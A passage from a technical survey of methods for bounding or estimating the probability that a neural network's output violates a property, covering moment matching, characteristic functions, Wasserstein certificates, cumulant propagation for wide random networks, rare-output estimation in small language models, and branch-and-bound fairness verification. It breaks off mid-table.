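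Cantelli's inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold with these moments. It caps the probability that the third neuron exceeds 1.5 at 0.0105, but the true probability is 0.0128. The correct moments give a valid cap of 0.043. In a deep network, the inequality is therefore sound only if the moments are exact or have known bounds. Kuang and Lin point out that computing exact moments is #P-hard for networks with several layers.

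They also construct a case where the approximation fails completely. A first neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a second neuron switches on only if it receives more than 3, which never happens. Moment matching replaces the first neuron's output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. Increasing the weight after the second neuron can make the output error arbitrarily large.

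### What is lost without covariances

Many methods keep only the variances and treat the neurons of a layer as independent, which is called the mean-field approximation. This saves a lot of computation, since a layer of n neurons has n variances and about n²/2 covariances, but it can underestimate the variance of later layers. In Kuang and Lin's counterexample, a network copies a standard normal input into m neurons and averages them. The average equals the input, so its variance is 1, but the mean-field approximation treats the copies as independent and gives a variance of 1/m.

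In the two-neuron example, dropping the covariance introduces no error because the preactivations are independent. If we halve the standard deviation of x₂, both preactivations have variance 1.25 and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance after the ReLUs is then 0.2245. The first term of Wright and colleagues' series gives 0.1875, and the first two terms together give 0.2233. The variance of y is 1.301 with this covariance and 0.852 without it. Dropping the covariance lowers the Gaussian estimate of the violation probability from 0.032 to 0.011, while the true value is 0.067.

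Positive covariances between the ReLUs increase the output variance here because both output weights are positive. If the weights had opposite signs, these covariances would reduce the variance, and the mean-field approximation would overstate it. Without the covariances, one cannot tell whether the approximation overstates or understates the variance.

### How accurate the moments are in practice

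Thompson and McCrory, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, used a test network that estimates how much a lithium-ion battery has aged. It has two inputs and one hidden layer of 12 ReLUs. They computed the output's mean and variance for 40 test cells by formula and by random sampling. The typical difference in the mean between the two methods was 0.0022 with a thousand samples per cell and 0.000068 with a million. (Their text gives the last figure as below 0.00001, which contradicts their table.) The differences shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as sampling error does. This supports the formulas, which are exact for one hidden layer.

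Wright and colleagues tested deeper networks, where the Gaussian replacement introduces an error. They used fully connected and convolutional networks with four or eight layers and random weights, and Gaussian inputs with random means and covariances. For each of 200 inputs, they compared the computed moments with those of 75,000 samples. The computed means were within about 0.1% of the sampled means on average, and the sampled variances were 0.7% to 1.6% larger than the computed ones.

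They repeated the test on a trained convolutional network for handwritten digits, with Gaussian noise added to the images. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by another convolution that shrinks the image, and two fully connected layers. Across its ten outputs, the sampled variance exceeded the computed one by 0.1% to 0.9% on average. An earlier method, which replaces the network with a piecewise linear approximation, was off by 38% to 73% on the same outputs.

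These errors are small, but moment matching understates the variance in all 14 averages that Wright and colleagues report. Estimating the variance from a sample of 75,000 gives a random error of about half a percent, which explains much of the scatter between individual inputs but cannot explain a consistent bias over 200 of them.

Kuang and Lin tested their method on 36 random multilayer networks, each at three levels of input noise. They estimated the correct output mean and covariance by quasi-Monte Carlo simulation, which spreads its sample points more evenly than random sampling does. They then compared each method's Gaussian with the Gaussian that has this mean and covariance, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. At the highest noise level, the median divergence for linearisation, which replaces the network with its tangent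 at the mean input, was 340 times that of their method. For two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few carefully chosen inputs, the ratios were 33 and 2,000. These ratios don't show how large the error of Kuang and Lin's method is.

They also prove that, once the noise is small enough, halving its standard deviation divides the error of moment matching by about 16, compared with about 4 for linearisation. The theorem requires activation functions with bounded derivatives up to the fourth order, so it excludes ReLUs. The theorem covers errors only in the averages of smooth functions of the output. It gives no bound on the probability of a violation, because the indicator of a violation is not smooth: it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

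None of these comparisons gives the error in the probability of a rare output. Kuang and Lin suggest estimating the probability of misclassification by moment matching. In the two-neuron example, however, the estimate is 31% too low even though the moments are exact.

### Carrying the whole distribution of each neuron

The Gaussian shape causes part of the error. In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) try to keep the true shape instead, using Fourier transforms. The characteristic function of a random variable X is the expected value of exp(itX) as a function of the frequency t. It always exists and determines the distribution.

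If x has characteristic function ψ, then the affine map Wx + b has characteristic function exp(itᵀb)ψ(Wᵀt). For a ReLU, exp(it max(0, X)) equals exp(itX) when X is positive and 1 otherwise. Its expected value, which is the characteristic function of the ReLU's output, is therefore the part of X's characteristic function that comes from positive X, plus the probability that X is not positive. The Hilbert transform, an integral over all frequencies, gives both terms. At the network's output, another integral recovers the cumulative distribution function, which gives the violation probability.

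Combining neurons is difficult because a layer of n neurons has a joint characteristic function of n frequencies, and storing it on a grid would again take exponential memory. Pilipovsky and colleagues instead store one function per neuron and multiply them to get the characteristic function of a weighted sum. This is correct if the neurons are independent, but neurons that share inputs usually are not. Pilipovsky and colleagues do not list independence among their assumptions, and they claim to propagate the distribution without any loss of accuracy.

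The two-neuron example separates the two kinds of error. The table compares the methods for three choices of input noise, with the characteristic functions computed exactly.

| Standard deviations of x₁ and x₂ | True probability | Gaussian, with covariance | Gaussian, covariance dropped | Characteristic functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0793 | 0.0545 | 0.0545 | 0.0793 |
| 1 and ½ | 0.0669 | 0.0323 | 0.0112 | 0.0317 |
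| ½ and 1 | 0.0084 | 0.0023 | 0.0112 | 0.0317 |

When the standard deviations are equal, the neurons are independent and characteristic functions give the exact answer. In the other two rows, the preactivations have correlations of 0.6 and −0.6, but each preactivation has the same marginal distribution in both rows. A method that ignores the dependence must therefore give the same answer for both, although the true probabilities differ by a factor of eight. Characteristic functions give half the true probability in one row and almost four times the true probability in the other.

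Pilipovsky and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons. The inputs followed Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean or variance. Handling such inputs is an advantage over moment matching, which needs both. The computed probabilities differed from the fractions in 10,000 samples by about 0.02 on average at the finest settings and by 0.10 at the coarsest. For one network, the method computed a 23.6% probability that the output was safe, compared with 27.9% from the samples. Pilipovsky and colleagues attribute the inaccuracies in larger networks to the numerical transform, which handles the jump at zero after each ReLU badly. Some of the error probably comes from the dependence between neurons, and a finer grid would not remove that part.

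### A certified distance from the truth

The missing guarantee is a bound on how far an approximation can be from the true distribution. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) computes such a bound along with the approximation, measuring the error by the 2-Wasserstein distance W. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance between the true output Y and the approximate output Z over all ways of pairing them that preserve the distribution of each.

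Their approximation is a mixture of Gaussians, which can follow a lopsided distribution better than a single Gaussian can. They build it one layer at a time:

1. Replace the distribution of the preactivations with a finite set of points. Each point receives the probability of the region that lies closer to it than to any other point.
2. Pass the points through the activation function and the next affine map, which involves no further approximation. If the weights are random and Gaussian, each point becomes a Gaussian, and together they form a mixture.
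3. Merge similar Gaussians so that their number stays manageable, and return to the first step.

Adams and colleagues developed the method mainly for networks with random weights, but they say it also covers random inputs. With fixed weights, each Gaussian in the second step shrinks to a single point. The procedure then resembles the grid method of Zhang and Wiklicky, which evaluates a layer at the centres of cells, but it also bounds the error.

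Let Wₖ bound the distance at the preactivations of hidden layer k, and let cₖ and sₖ be the errors from merging Gaussians and from replacing them with points. By the triangle inequality, the total distance before the activation function is at most Wₖ + cₖ + sₖ. The rest of the step can stretch it by at most a factor Lₖ, so

Wₖ₊₁ = Lₖ(Wₖ + cₖ + sₖ), starting from W₁ = 0.

A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so when the weights are fixed, Lₖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector.

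Adams and colleagues give an example of a network with two hidden layers of one neuron each and stretch factors of 0.5 and 0.41. For a target distance of 0.2, they allow errors of 0.49 for the points in the first layer, 0.02 for merging, and 0.22 for the points in the second layer. The recursion gives 0.41 × (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.02 + 0.22) = 0.199. By placing the points better, they certify a distance of 0.12 with five Gaussians in the final mixture instead of ten.

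Adams and colleagues prove that using enough points makes the bound as small as desired. In the worst case, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. They report that a few neurons usually hold most of the variance, so one point is enough for many of the others. Depth is a separate problem because the layers' stretch factors multiply. Six layers with a factor of 2 each would enlarge an error from the first layer 64 times.

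### From a distance to a violation probability

A small Wasserstein distance does not directly bound the probability of an event, because a tiny shift can carry a lot of probability across a threshold. The remedy is to enlarge the event a little. Let A be the set of bad outputs and Aʳ the set of all points within distance r of A. If Y lies in A, then either Z lies in Aʳ or Y and Z are more than r apart. For a p-Wasserstein distance W, which uses the p-th power where the 2-Wasserstein distance uses the square, Markov's inequality limits the probability of the second case to (W/r)ᵖ. Hence

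P(Y in A) ≤ P(Z in Aʳ) + (W/r)ᵖ.

This holds for every r > 0, so one can choose the r that gives the smallest bound. Applying the same argument to the safe outputs gives a lower bound.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the approximation is perfect but we have certified only W ≤ 0.1. The best upper bound on the violation probability is then 0.173, with r about 0.5, and the best lower bound is 0.016. Certifying W ≤ 0.01 narrows the range to between 0.063 and 0.097. The gap shrinks only as W to the power ⅔, because a smaller r makes the second term larger, so reducing the gap tenfold requires a W about 32 times smaller.

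A bound W on the 2-Wasserstein distance also lets us apply Cantelli's inequality to deep networks. The true mean and standard deviation each differ from the approximation's by at most W, so adding W to both before applying the inequality gives a valid bound, as long as the adjusted mean stays below the threshold. With W = 0.1, the Cantelli bound in the two-neuron example rises from 0.280 to 0.339.

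Such certificates require many points even here. Let D be the mean squared error of replacing a standard normal variable with N points. Each of the two preactivations has variance 2, so their total mean squared error is 4D. The output weights (1, 1) can stretch distances by a factor of √2, so W = √(8D). With evenly spaced points and Adams and colleagues' bound on D, a certificate of 0.1 requires 137 points per neuron, or 18,769 in total. A certificate of 0.01 requires about 2.7 million in total.

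Interval arithmetic on the same 18,769 cells gives a tighter bound on the probability that the output exceeds 3. The output varies by at most 0.183 on each cell, so only cells with outputs within 0.183 of 3 can remain undecided. Their total probability is at most 0.032, compared with a gap of 0.157 from the Wasserstein certificate. The certificate is looser because it holds for every event at once, while the interval bound applies only to this event.

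## Wide random networks: cumulant propagation compared with sampling

Moment matching treats every preactivation as Gaussian, so its error depends on how far the true distributions are from Gaussian. Cumulant propagation also tracks numbers that describe this difference and uses them to correct the result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or fully connected networks) with random weights and compares it with Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs. For networks with few layers, cumulant propagation needs far less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. Its results are still estimates, and the method does not yet extend to trained networks.

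### Cumulants and width

The cumulants of a random variable X are a sequence of numbers that describe its distribution, starting with the mean μ and the variance σ². The third cumulant is E[(X − μ)³], which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth is E[(X − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴, which is usually positive if the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero.

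Several variables together have joint cumulants, of which the covariance is the simplest. The general definition writes an expected product as a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into groups, with one cumulant κ per group. For three variables this gives

E[X₁X₂X₃] = κ(X₁, X₂, X₃) + κ(X₁)κ(X₂, X₃) + κ(X₂)κ(X₁, X₃) + κ(X₃)κ(X₁, X₂) + κ(X₁)κ(X₂)κ(X₃),

which determines κ(X₁, X₂, X₃), because everything else in the equation is a moment, a mean or a covariance.

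Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by w multiplies its r-th cumulant by wʳ. In the two-neuron example, each ReLU output has third cumulant 0.923 and the two are independent, so y has third cumulant 1.847.

The same two rules explain why wide networks are easier. If a neuron adds up n independent ReLU outputs of this kind with weights of ±1/√n, its variance is 0.682 for any n. Its third cumulant is a sum of n terms, each ±0.923/n^(3/2), and if the signs are random, most of the sum cancels and about 0.923/n remains. For n = 256 that is 0.0036, compared with 0.058 if all the signs were the same. The fourth cumulant also shrinks like 1/n, although its terms don't cancel, because the fourth powers of the weights are positive. The fifth and sixth shrink like 1/n².

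This calculation is only a heuristic, because neurons in a real layer depend on each other. Wu and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the cumulants of random networks with polynomial activation functions still shrink at these rates.

### The average is over inputs, not over networks

The networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons and n outputs. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard initialization for ReLU networks. Once drawn, the weights stay fixed, and the task is to find the mean output of that network over standard normal inputs.

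The algorithm therefore takes the weights of one network as its input. Most of the theory of wide random networks instead fixes the network's input and averages over the weights. That average would be useless here because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be positive as negative. The mean output over all networks is therefore zero, while any one network has its own nonzero mean. Wu and colleagues average over networks only when they score the errors.

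A violation probability is also the mean output of the network if we add a final activation function that equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

### The algorithm

The user chooses a maximum order K, and the algorithm stores estimates of all cumulants up to that order for the current layer.

1. At the input, the covariance matrix is the identity and all other cumulants are zero.
2. A weight matrix W turns the cumulants of X into those of Z = WX. For the third order, κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) is the sum of WᵢₐWⱼᵦWₖ꜀κ(Xₐ, Xᵦ, X꜀) over all a, b and c. This step adds no error.
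3. An activation function f calls for an approximation, described below.
4. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated mean outputs.

For the third step, let Y be a Gaussian with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the preactivation Z. Then

E[f(Z)] = E[f(Y)] + (κ₃/6)c₃ + (κ₄/24)c₄ + (κ₃²/72)c₆ + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are cumulants of Z and cₖ is the k-th derivative of E[f(Y)] with respect to μ. The numbers cₖ are called Hermite coefficients. They exist for the ReLU despite its corner, since the Gaussian average is smooth. With a = μ/σ, three derivatives of μΦ(a) + σφ(a) give c₃ = −aφ(a)/σ².

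The last section added the neuron ReLU(y − 3) to the two-neuron example. Moment matching estimated its mean as 0.027, but the true value is 0.065. With κ₃ = 1.847 and c₃ = 0.130, the third-order term adds 0.040, so the estimate becomes 0.067.

A longer formula using the same quantities gives the joint cumulants of several neurons after the activation. It sums over the ways in which cumulants of the preactivations can link the neurons, and the algorithm drops the terms that are too small to matter at the chosen order. For K = 2, the result is a simplified form of moment matching that keeps only the first term of Wright and colleagues' series for the covariance of two ReLU outputs. In a random network of width 256, two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/√256, or 0.06. The next term in the series contains the square of this covariance, which is about 0.004.

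This shortcut fails for the covariance of a neuron with itself, because neither a variance nor its powers shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. For example, they rewrite κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ) as κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ) − 2κ(Xᵢ)κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), and expand the squared activation function as a separate function. For odd K, they also track one summary number for the next order, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

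Storage grows quickly with K. At width n = 256, the third-order cumulants form a table of 16.8 million entries, or 2.8 million after removing duplicates. A factorised version of the algorithm stores the same table as a combination of smaller ones with about n² entries. It gives the same answer and reduces the running time by a factor of about n, although the running time now grows with the square of the depth.

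### Error against computation

Sampling with N inputs has a mean squared error proportional to 1/N. For a fixed depth, each input takes about n² operations, so reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation has a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. With the smallest K that brings this error down to ε², the basic version takes at most about n²/ε² operations, the same as sampling. The factorised version takes about n/ε², which is fewer than sampling by a factor of n.

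The theorem comes with several conditions:

- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes the ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe that the proof extends to it but have not carried this out.
- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The tolerance ε² shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For the factor of n, it must also be no larger than about 1/n².
- The error is an average over random networks, so an individual network may do worse.

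The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no error bound for a network of width 256. The output of cumulant propagation is an estimate in the sense used so far. Sampling at least supports a confidence statement about the given network, whatever its weights.

### Experiments with ReLU networks

To test realistic widths, Wu and colleagues drew weights with five random seeds and found the true means by running each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. With four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of their algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude in the number of arithmetic operations, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about ten.

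The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. It was around a factor of 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 16 at K = 4, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The algorithm does badly in narrow networks, where raising K can make it worse.

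Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling is also smaller in running time than in arithmetic operations. On a graphics processor, cumulant propagation still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it is often slower. The implementation is unoptimised Python, so better code would probably recover part of the lost advantage.

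### Rare outputs

The tail experiment replaced the last of the four activation functions with a threshold that outputs 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as much compute as sampling 5,695 inputs. An event with a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times lower than 1/5,695, appears in only about one in a hundred samples of that size, so the typical error of sampling is ten times the probability itself. At that probability, cumulant propagation had a typical error below 30%, and it remained more accurate than every other method until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

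One of those other methods, which fits a Gaussian to sampled preactivations, did about as well as computing the mean and variance by cumulant propagation. Most of its error therefore came from leaving out the third and higher cumulants. For the rarest events, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

The two-neuron example shows why adding a few more cumulants does not make the estimated probability of a very rare event accurate. The table applies the series to the probability that y exceeds a threshold.

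| Terms kept | Threshold 3 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.0545 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Third cumulant added | 0.0880 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Fourth cumulant and square of the third added | 0.0706 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| True probability | 0.0793 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At threshold 3, the third cumulant cuts the error from 31% to 11%, but adding the next terms produces an equally large error in the opposite direction. At threshold 10, the best estimate is still almost 6,000 times too small. A two-neuron network is an unfair test of a method built for wide networks, because the cumulants are large when there are so few neurons. However, the series also starts from a Gaussian in wide networks, and a Gaussian gives little information about the tail far enough out.

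### Training a network without samples

The estimates are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can train a network on them. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. Both networks had four hidden layers. The teacher was a random network of width 16, and the student had width 8. To estimate the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs, Wu and colleagues treated them as one larger network that receives every input twice, and computed its output means and covariances with K = 2.

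The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with stochastic gradient descent using the same compute per step. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method works well only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. The method's errors are also systematic and can add up from step to step, whereas errors from random batches tend to cancel.

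### Why estimate without sampling?

The idea goes back to Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They study reasoning that falls short of proof and that further evidence may overturn. This reasoning treats two quantities as independent by default, until there is a reason to think otherwise. They ask whether a procedure called a "heuristic estimator" could make all the sensible inferences of this kind without also accepting spurious arguments. An appendix introduces cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which consist of additions and multiplications. Setting a joint cumulant to zero means presuming that the variables have no connection beyond those already counted.

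The practical aim is to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* formalises this as estimating the expected value of C(M(x)) over random inputs x, where M is the model and C is a detector that marks catastrophic outputs. Even with a perfect detector, sampling is extremely slow if catastrophes are rare. Training has the same difficulty, because stochastic gradient descent may never sample an input that triggers a catastrophe, and then gets no signal to correct it. With a good estimate computed from the weights, training could penalise catastrophic behaviour before it had ever occurred.

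Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that analyzing the weights can always match sampling, given a record of how training or some other process selected them. For two chess programs, this would mean estimating how often one beats the other without having them play. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold, and the present results support it only for weights drawn at random.

### Rare outputs of small language models

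Work on trained models has so far used other methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) estimate the probability that a model ranks a given token (a word or piece of a word) first as the continuation of a text drawn from a fixed distribution. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internals beat naive sampling at this task.

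*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the same methods on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling searches for texts that trigger the target and reweights them to correct for the search. For the rarest targets, it often found no such texts and gave an estimate of zero.

The other main method, quadratic logit decomposition, works on the activations just before the model scores the tokens. It rescales these activation vectors so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each vector into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder turns n samples into n² artificial ones. This would be correct if the two parts were independent, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. If s is a standard normal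 variable, for example, s and s² are uncorrelated even though s determines s². In practice, the method tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare events.

Parulekar and Liu instead fit a distribution to the activations and approach the target in stages. Each stage estimates the chance that an activation past one threshold is also past the next, and the method multiplies these estimates. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method is unbiased only for the fitted distribution, so its accuracy for the model depends on the fit.

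These experiments show that a model's activations can help estimate rare events after training. They provide little evidence about cumulant propagation, since all these methods still run the model on sampled or searched inputs.

### Deep networks and trained networks

Depth remains a problem even with random weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the Alignment Research Center's methods break down as depth grows and invites others to improve them. In the contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, entrants estimate the mean activations of random ReLU networks by any method within a fixed computing budget. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then changed to width 1,024 and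 16 layers to give cumulant methods a better chance, with submissions open until 17 October 2026.

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a write-up that one entrant produced with an AI model, gives results for the first phase. Over 100 networks, covariance propagation had a mean squared error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling with 5,000 inputs. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, sampling used nearly six times as many operations, so the two would be close if they used the same number. Simple improvements to sampling, such as pairing each input with its negative, then put it clearly ahead. Replacing the approximate covariances with exact ones made covariance propagation slightly less accurate, apparently because two of its errors partly cancel.

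Training removes the randomness that keeps the cumulants small. In the earlier calculation with 256 inputs, the neuron's third cumulant was about 0.0036 with random signs and 0.058 with equal signs. If training put all the weight on a single input, the cumulant would be 0.92, as large as in a network of width one. According to the centre's account of the method, specific higher-order deviations can become much more important in trained networks, and the algorithm would have to track them.

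Low orders may still work well for ordinary outputs. On the trained digit classifier in the previous section, moment matching estimated the variances to within 1%. Wu and colleagues also cite Fischer and others (2022), who used covariance propagation to train small models on handwritten digits. Neither result concerns rare outputs, which depend more on the higher cumulants.

Matching sampling by analysing the weights can be too hard even for small trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the centre would consider matching sampling in this way "a major research breakthrough".

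The centre proposes giving the algorithm advice about which deviations to track, and updating that advice after every training step. The advice might describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the theory of random networks would apply again. The centre doubts that this will work quite as stated, because a model might begin by computing a function of its weights that is practically impossible to invert. The structure that matters could then lie in the output of that function rather than in the weights.

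## Income classifiers and ACAS Xu: splitting the input space into boxes

Splitting the input space into boxes gives sound probability bounds, whereas moment matching and cumulant propagation mostly give estimates. Splitting works for any trained network that bound propagation can handle, as long as the network has few inputs. Its main test cases are the ACAS Xu networks and classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

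### Cutting, proving and adding up

The method is a form of branch and bound, a scheme that dates from optimisation research around 1960.

1. Start with one box that contains all inputs.
2. Use bound propagation to bound the output over the box. If every output within the bounds meets the property, the box is safe. If every one breaks it, the box is unsafe. Otherwise the box is undecided.
3. Add the probability of a safe box to a total S, and that of an unsafe box to a total U.
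4. Cut an undecided box in two and return to step 2 with both halves.

At any moment, the violation probability p lies between U and 1 − S, by the argument of the first section, provided that the sums count no probability twice. If the inputs have a density, this condition holds because two boxes overlap at most along a shared face, which has probability zero. For whole-number inputs, a shared face could have positive probability, so the cut has to fall between two values, such as dividing the range from 0 to 9 into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9.

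The gap between the bounds is the undecided mass. It can never grow, because a decided box stays decided.

In the two-neuron example, three regions settle most of the probability:

| Region | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 1.5 | unsafe | 0.067 |
| x₁ ≤ 0 and \|x₂\| ≤ 3 | safe | 0.499 |
| 0 < x₁ ≤ 1.5 and \|x₂\| ≤ 1.5 | safe | 0.375 |
| everything else | undecided | 0.059 |

The second region is safe because at most one ReLU is on when x₁ ≤ 0, and the output is then at most |x₂|. In the third, y is the larger of 2x₁ and x₁ + |x₂|, and neither exceeds 3. The safe regions add up to 0.874, so

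0.067 ≤ p ≤ 0.126.

Nearly all of the undecided mass lies where 0 < x₁ ≤ 1.5 and |x₂| > 1.5. Cutting this strip at x₁ = 0.75 and |x₂| = 2.25 gives four kinds of box. The output is x₁ + |x₂| throughout the strip, so the boxes where x₁ and |x₂| are both small are safe (mass 0.030), and those where both are large are unsafe (mass 0.004). The bounds become 0.071 and 0.096, and the true value is 0.079. This takes 13 boxes in all, whereas the grid of 49 equal cells in an earlier section gave bounds of 0.007 and 0.317.

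The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because we placed the cuts knowing where the boundary lies and used the exact maximum of y in the third region. A linear relaxation can only approach that maximum by further cutting. At the corner (1.5, 1.5), one ReLU switches exactly where the output reaches 3. On a box of side h in that corner, the relaxation proves only y ≤ 3 + h/2, so a box there always stays undecided, though its probability shrinks to zero as the cutting continues.

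### When the bounds converge

Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability under four conditions:

- The output bounds over a box shrink to a single value as the box shrinks to a point.
- The rule for choosing where to cut eventually cuts every dimension.
- The rule for choosing a box eventually reaches every undecided box that has positive probability.
- The output lies exactly on the threshold with probability zero.

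Interval arithmetic and CROWN, a widely used linear relaxation, both meet the first condition, although splitting a box can temporarily loosen CROWN's bounds. For example, over the range from −3 to 2, CROWN bounds a ReLU from below by the constant 0. Over the smaller range from −1 to 2, it uses the line z instead, which falls below 0 to −1. CROWN still meets the condition because, as Boetius and colleagues show, its bounds always lie within those of a cruder method whose bounds do shrink steadily.

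The last condition excludes networks whose output equals the threshold over a whole region. The output bounds there could approach the threshold from both sides without ever becoming tight enough to decide the comparison. Moving the threshold slightly avoids the problem.

The theorem says nothing about speed. Soundness needs none of the four conditions, so a user who stops early still has valid bounds.

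### Fairness as a ratio of probabilities

Some properties combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, compares how often a classifier says yes to two groups:

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ γ,

where γ is often 0.8. Each conditional probability is itself a ratio, so the left side contains four probabilities, such as the probability that a person belongs to the disadvantaged group and gets a yes.

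Bounds on the four probabilities give bounds on the ratio by interval arithmetic. Suppose the rate of yes answers is between 0.30 and 0.32 for women and between 0.35 and 0.37 for men. The ratio is then between 0.30/0.37 ≈ 0.81 and 0.32/0.35 ≈ 0.91. These bounds prove parity for γ = 0.8, but they are too loose to decide it for γ = 0.85, so in that case the algorithm has to keep splitting boxes. If the true ratio were exactly γ, the algorithm might never finish.

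FairSquare, which Albarghouthi and three co-authors published in 2017, already divided the inputs into boxes, integrated the input distribution over them and refined the bounds until it could decide the inequality. To find new boxes, it calls an SMT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas containing arithmetic. These searches require a lot of computation. PV (for "probabilistic verification"), the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, replaces them with simple cuts and bound propagation, which a computer can run on many boxes at once.

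### How PV chooses its cuts

PV always works on the undecided boxes with the largest probability, because deciding those would tighten the bounds the most. FairSquare inspired this rule.

Choosing which dimension to cut is harder. The simplest rule cuts the longest edge, but a long edge may belong to an input that hardly affects the output. PV's preferred rule tries a cut in every dimension, computes quick interval bounds for the resulting halves, and keeps the cut that brings one of the halves closest to being decided. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, PV solved all 18 fairness problems from FairSquare's original evaluation with this rule, but only eight with the longest-edge rule.

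The better rule does not satisfy the second convergence condition, because it might ignore some dimension forever. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version of PV used in the main experiments. Cutting the longest edge at every tenth level restores the guarantee. That version also solved all 18 problems but took slightly longer.

The cut itself depends on the kind of input:

- PV halves a bounded continuous range. It cuts an unbounded one at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it needs no truncation. In the two-neuron example, it could reach the useful cut x₁ = 1.5 after cutting at 0, 1 and 2.
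- A category such as marital status enters the network as several numbers, one per possible value, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. PV separates one value from all the others.
- For correlated Gaussian inputs, PV puts an affine layer in front of the network, as the first section described, and cuts the independent variables that enter this layer.

Other distributions are possible if the probability of a box has a closed formula. These include Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from conditional ones, such as education given age. If the inputs must also satisfy linear constraints that do not form a box, PV bounds the probability that an input meets the constraints and the probability that it meets both the constraints and the property. The second probability divided by the first is the probability of the property given the constraints.

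### Income classifiers

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) claim in the final version of *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that PV cuts solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. The comparison with FairSquare is the best-controlled test of this claim because both tools ran on the same computer.

The 18 problems combine three networks, three input distributions and two definitions of fairness. Each network has one hidden layer of one or two neurons. The networks predict income from age and years of education, and one also uses capital gains. FairSquare solved 14 of the problems within 15 minutes. On those 14, FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657 seconds, while PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17 seconds. PV solved the other four in less than a minute each.

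PV found all 18 cases fair, but the input distributions allow negative ages, and some verdicts change under more realistic distributions. PV could not solve one of the more realistic cases within 15 minutes, although it solved the original version in 56 seconds. According to Boetius and colleagues, this network probably has a complicated boundary between yes and no in a region that the realistic distribution makes more likely.

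They also built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from about 100,000 records of a 2018 US census survey. Its eight versions use between one and eight facts about a person, starting with sex and adding age last. Each version has a network with ten hidden neurons, and the task is to determine whether that network satisfies demographic parity between the sexes.

| Facts used | Possible inputs | PV's running time |
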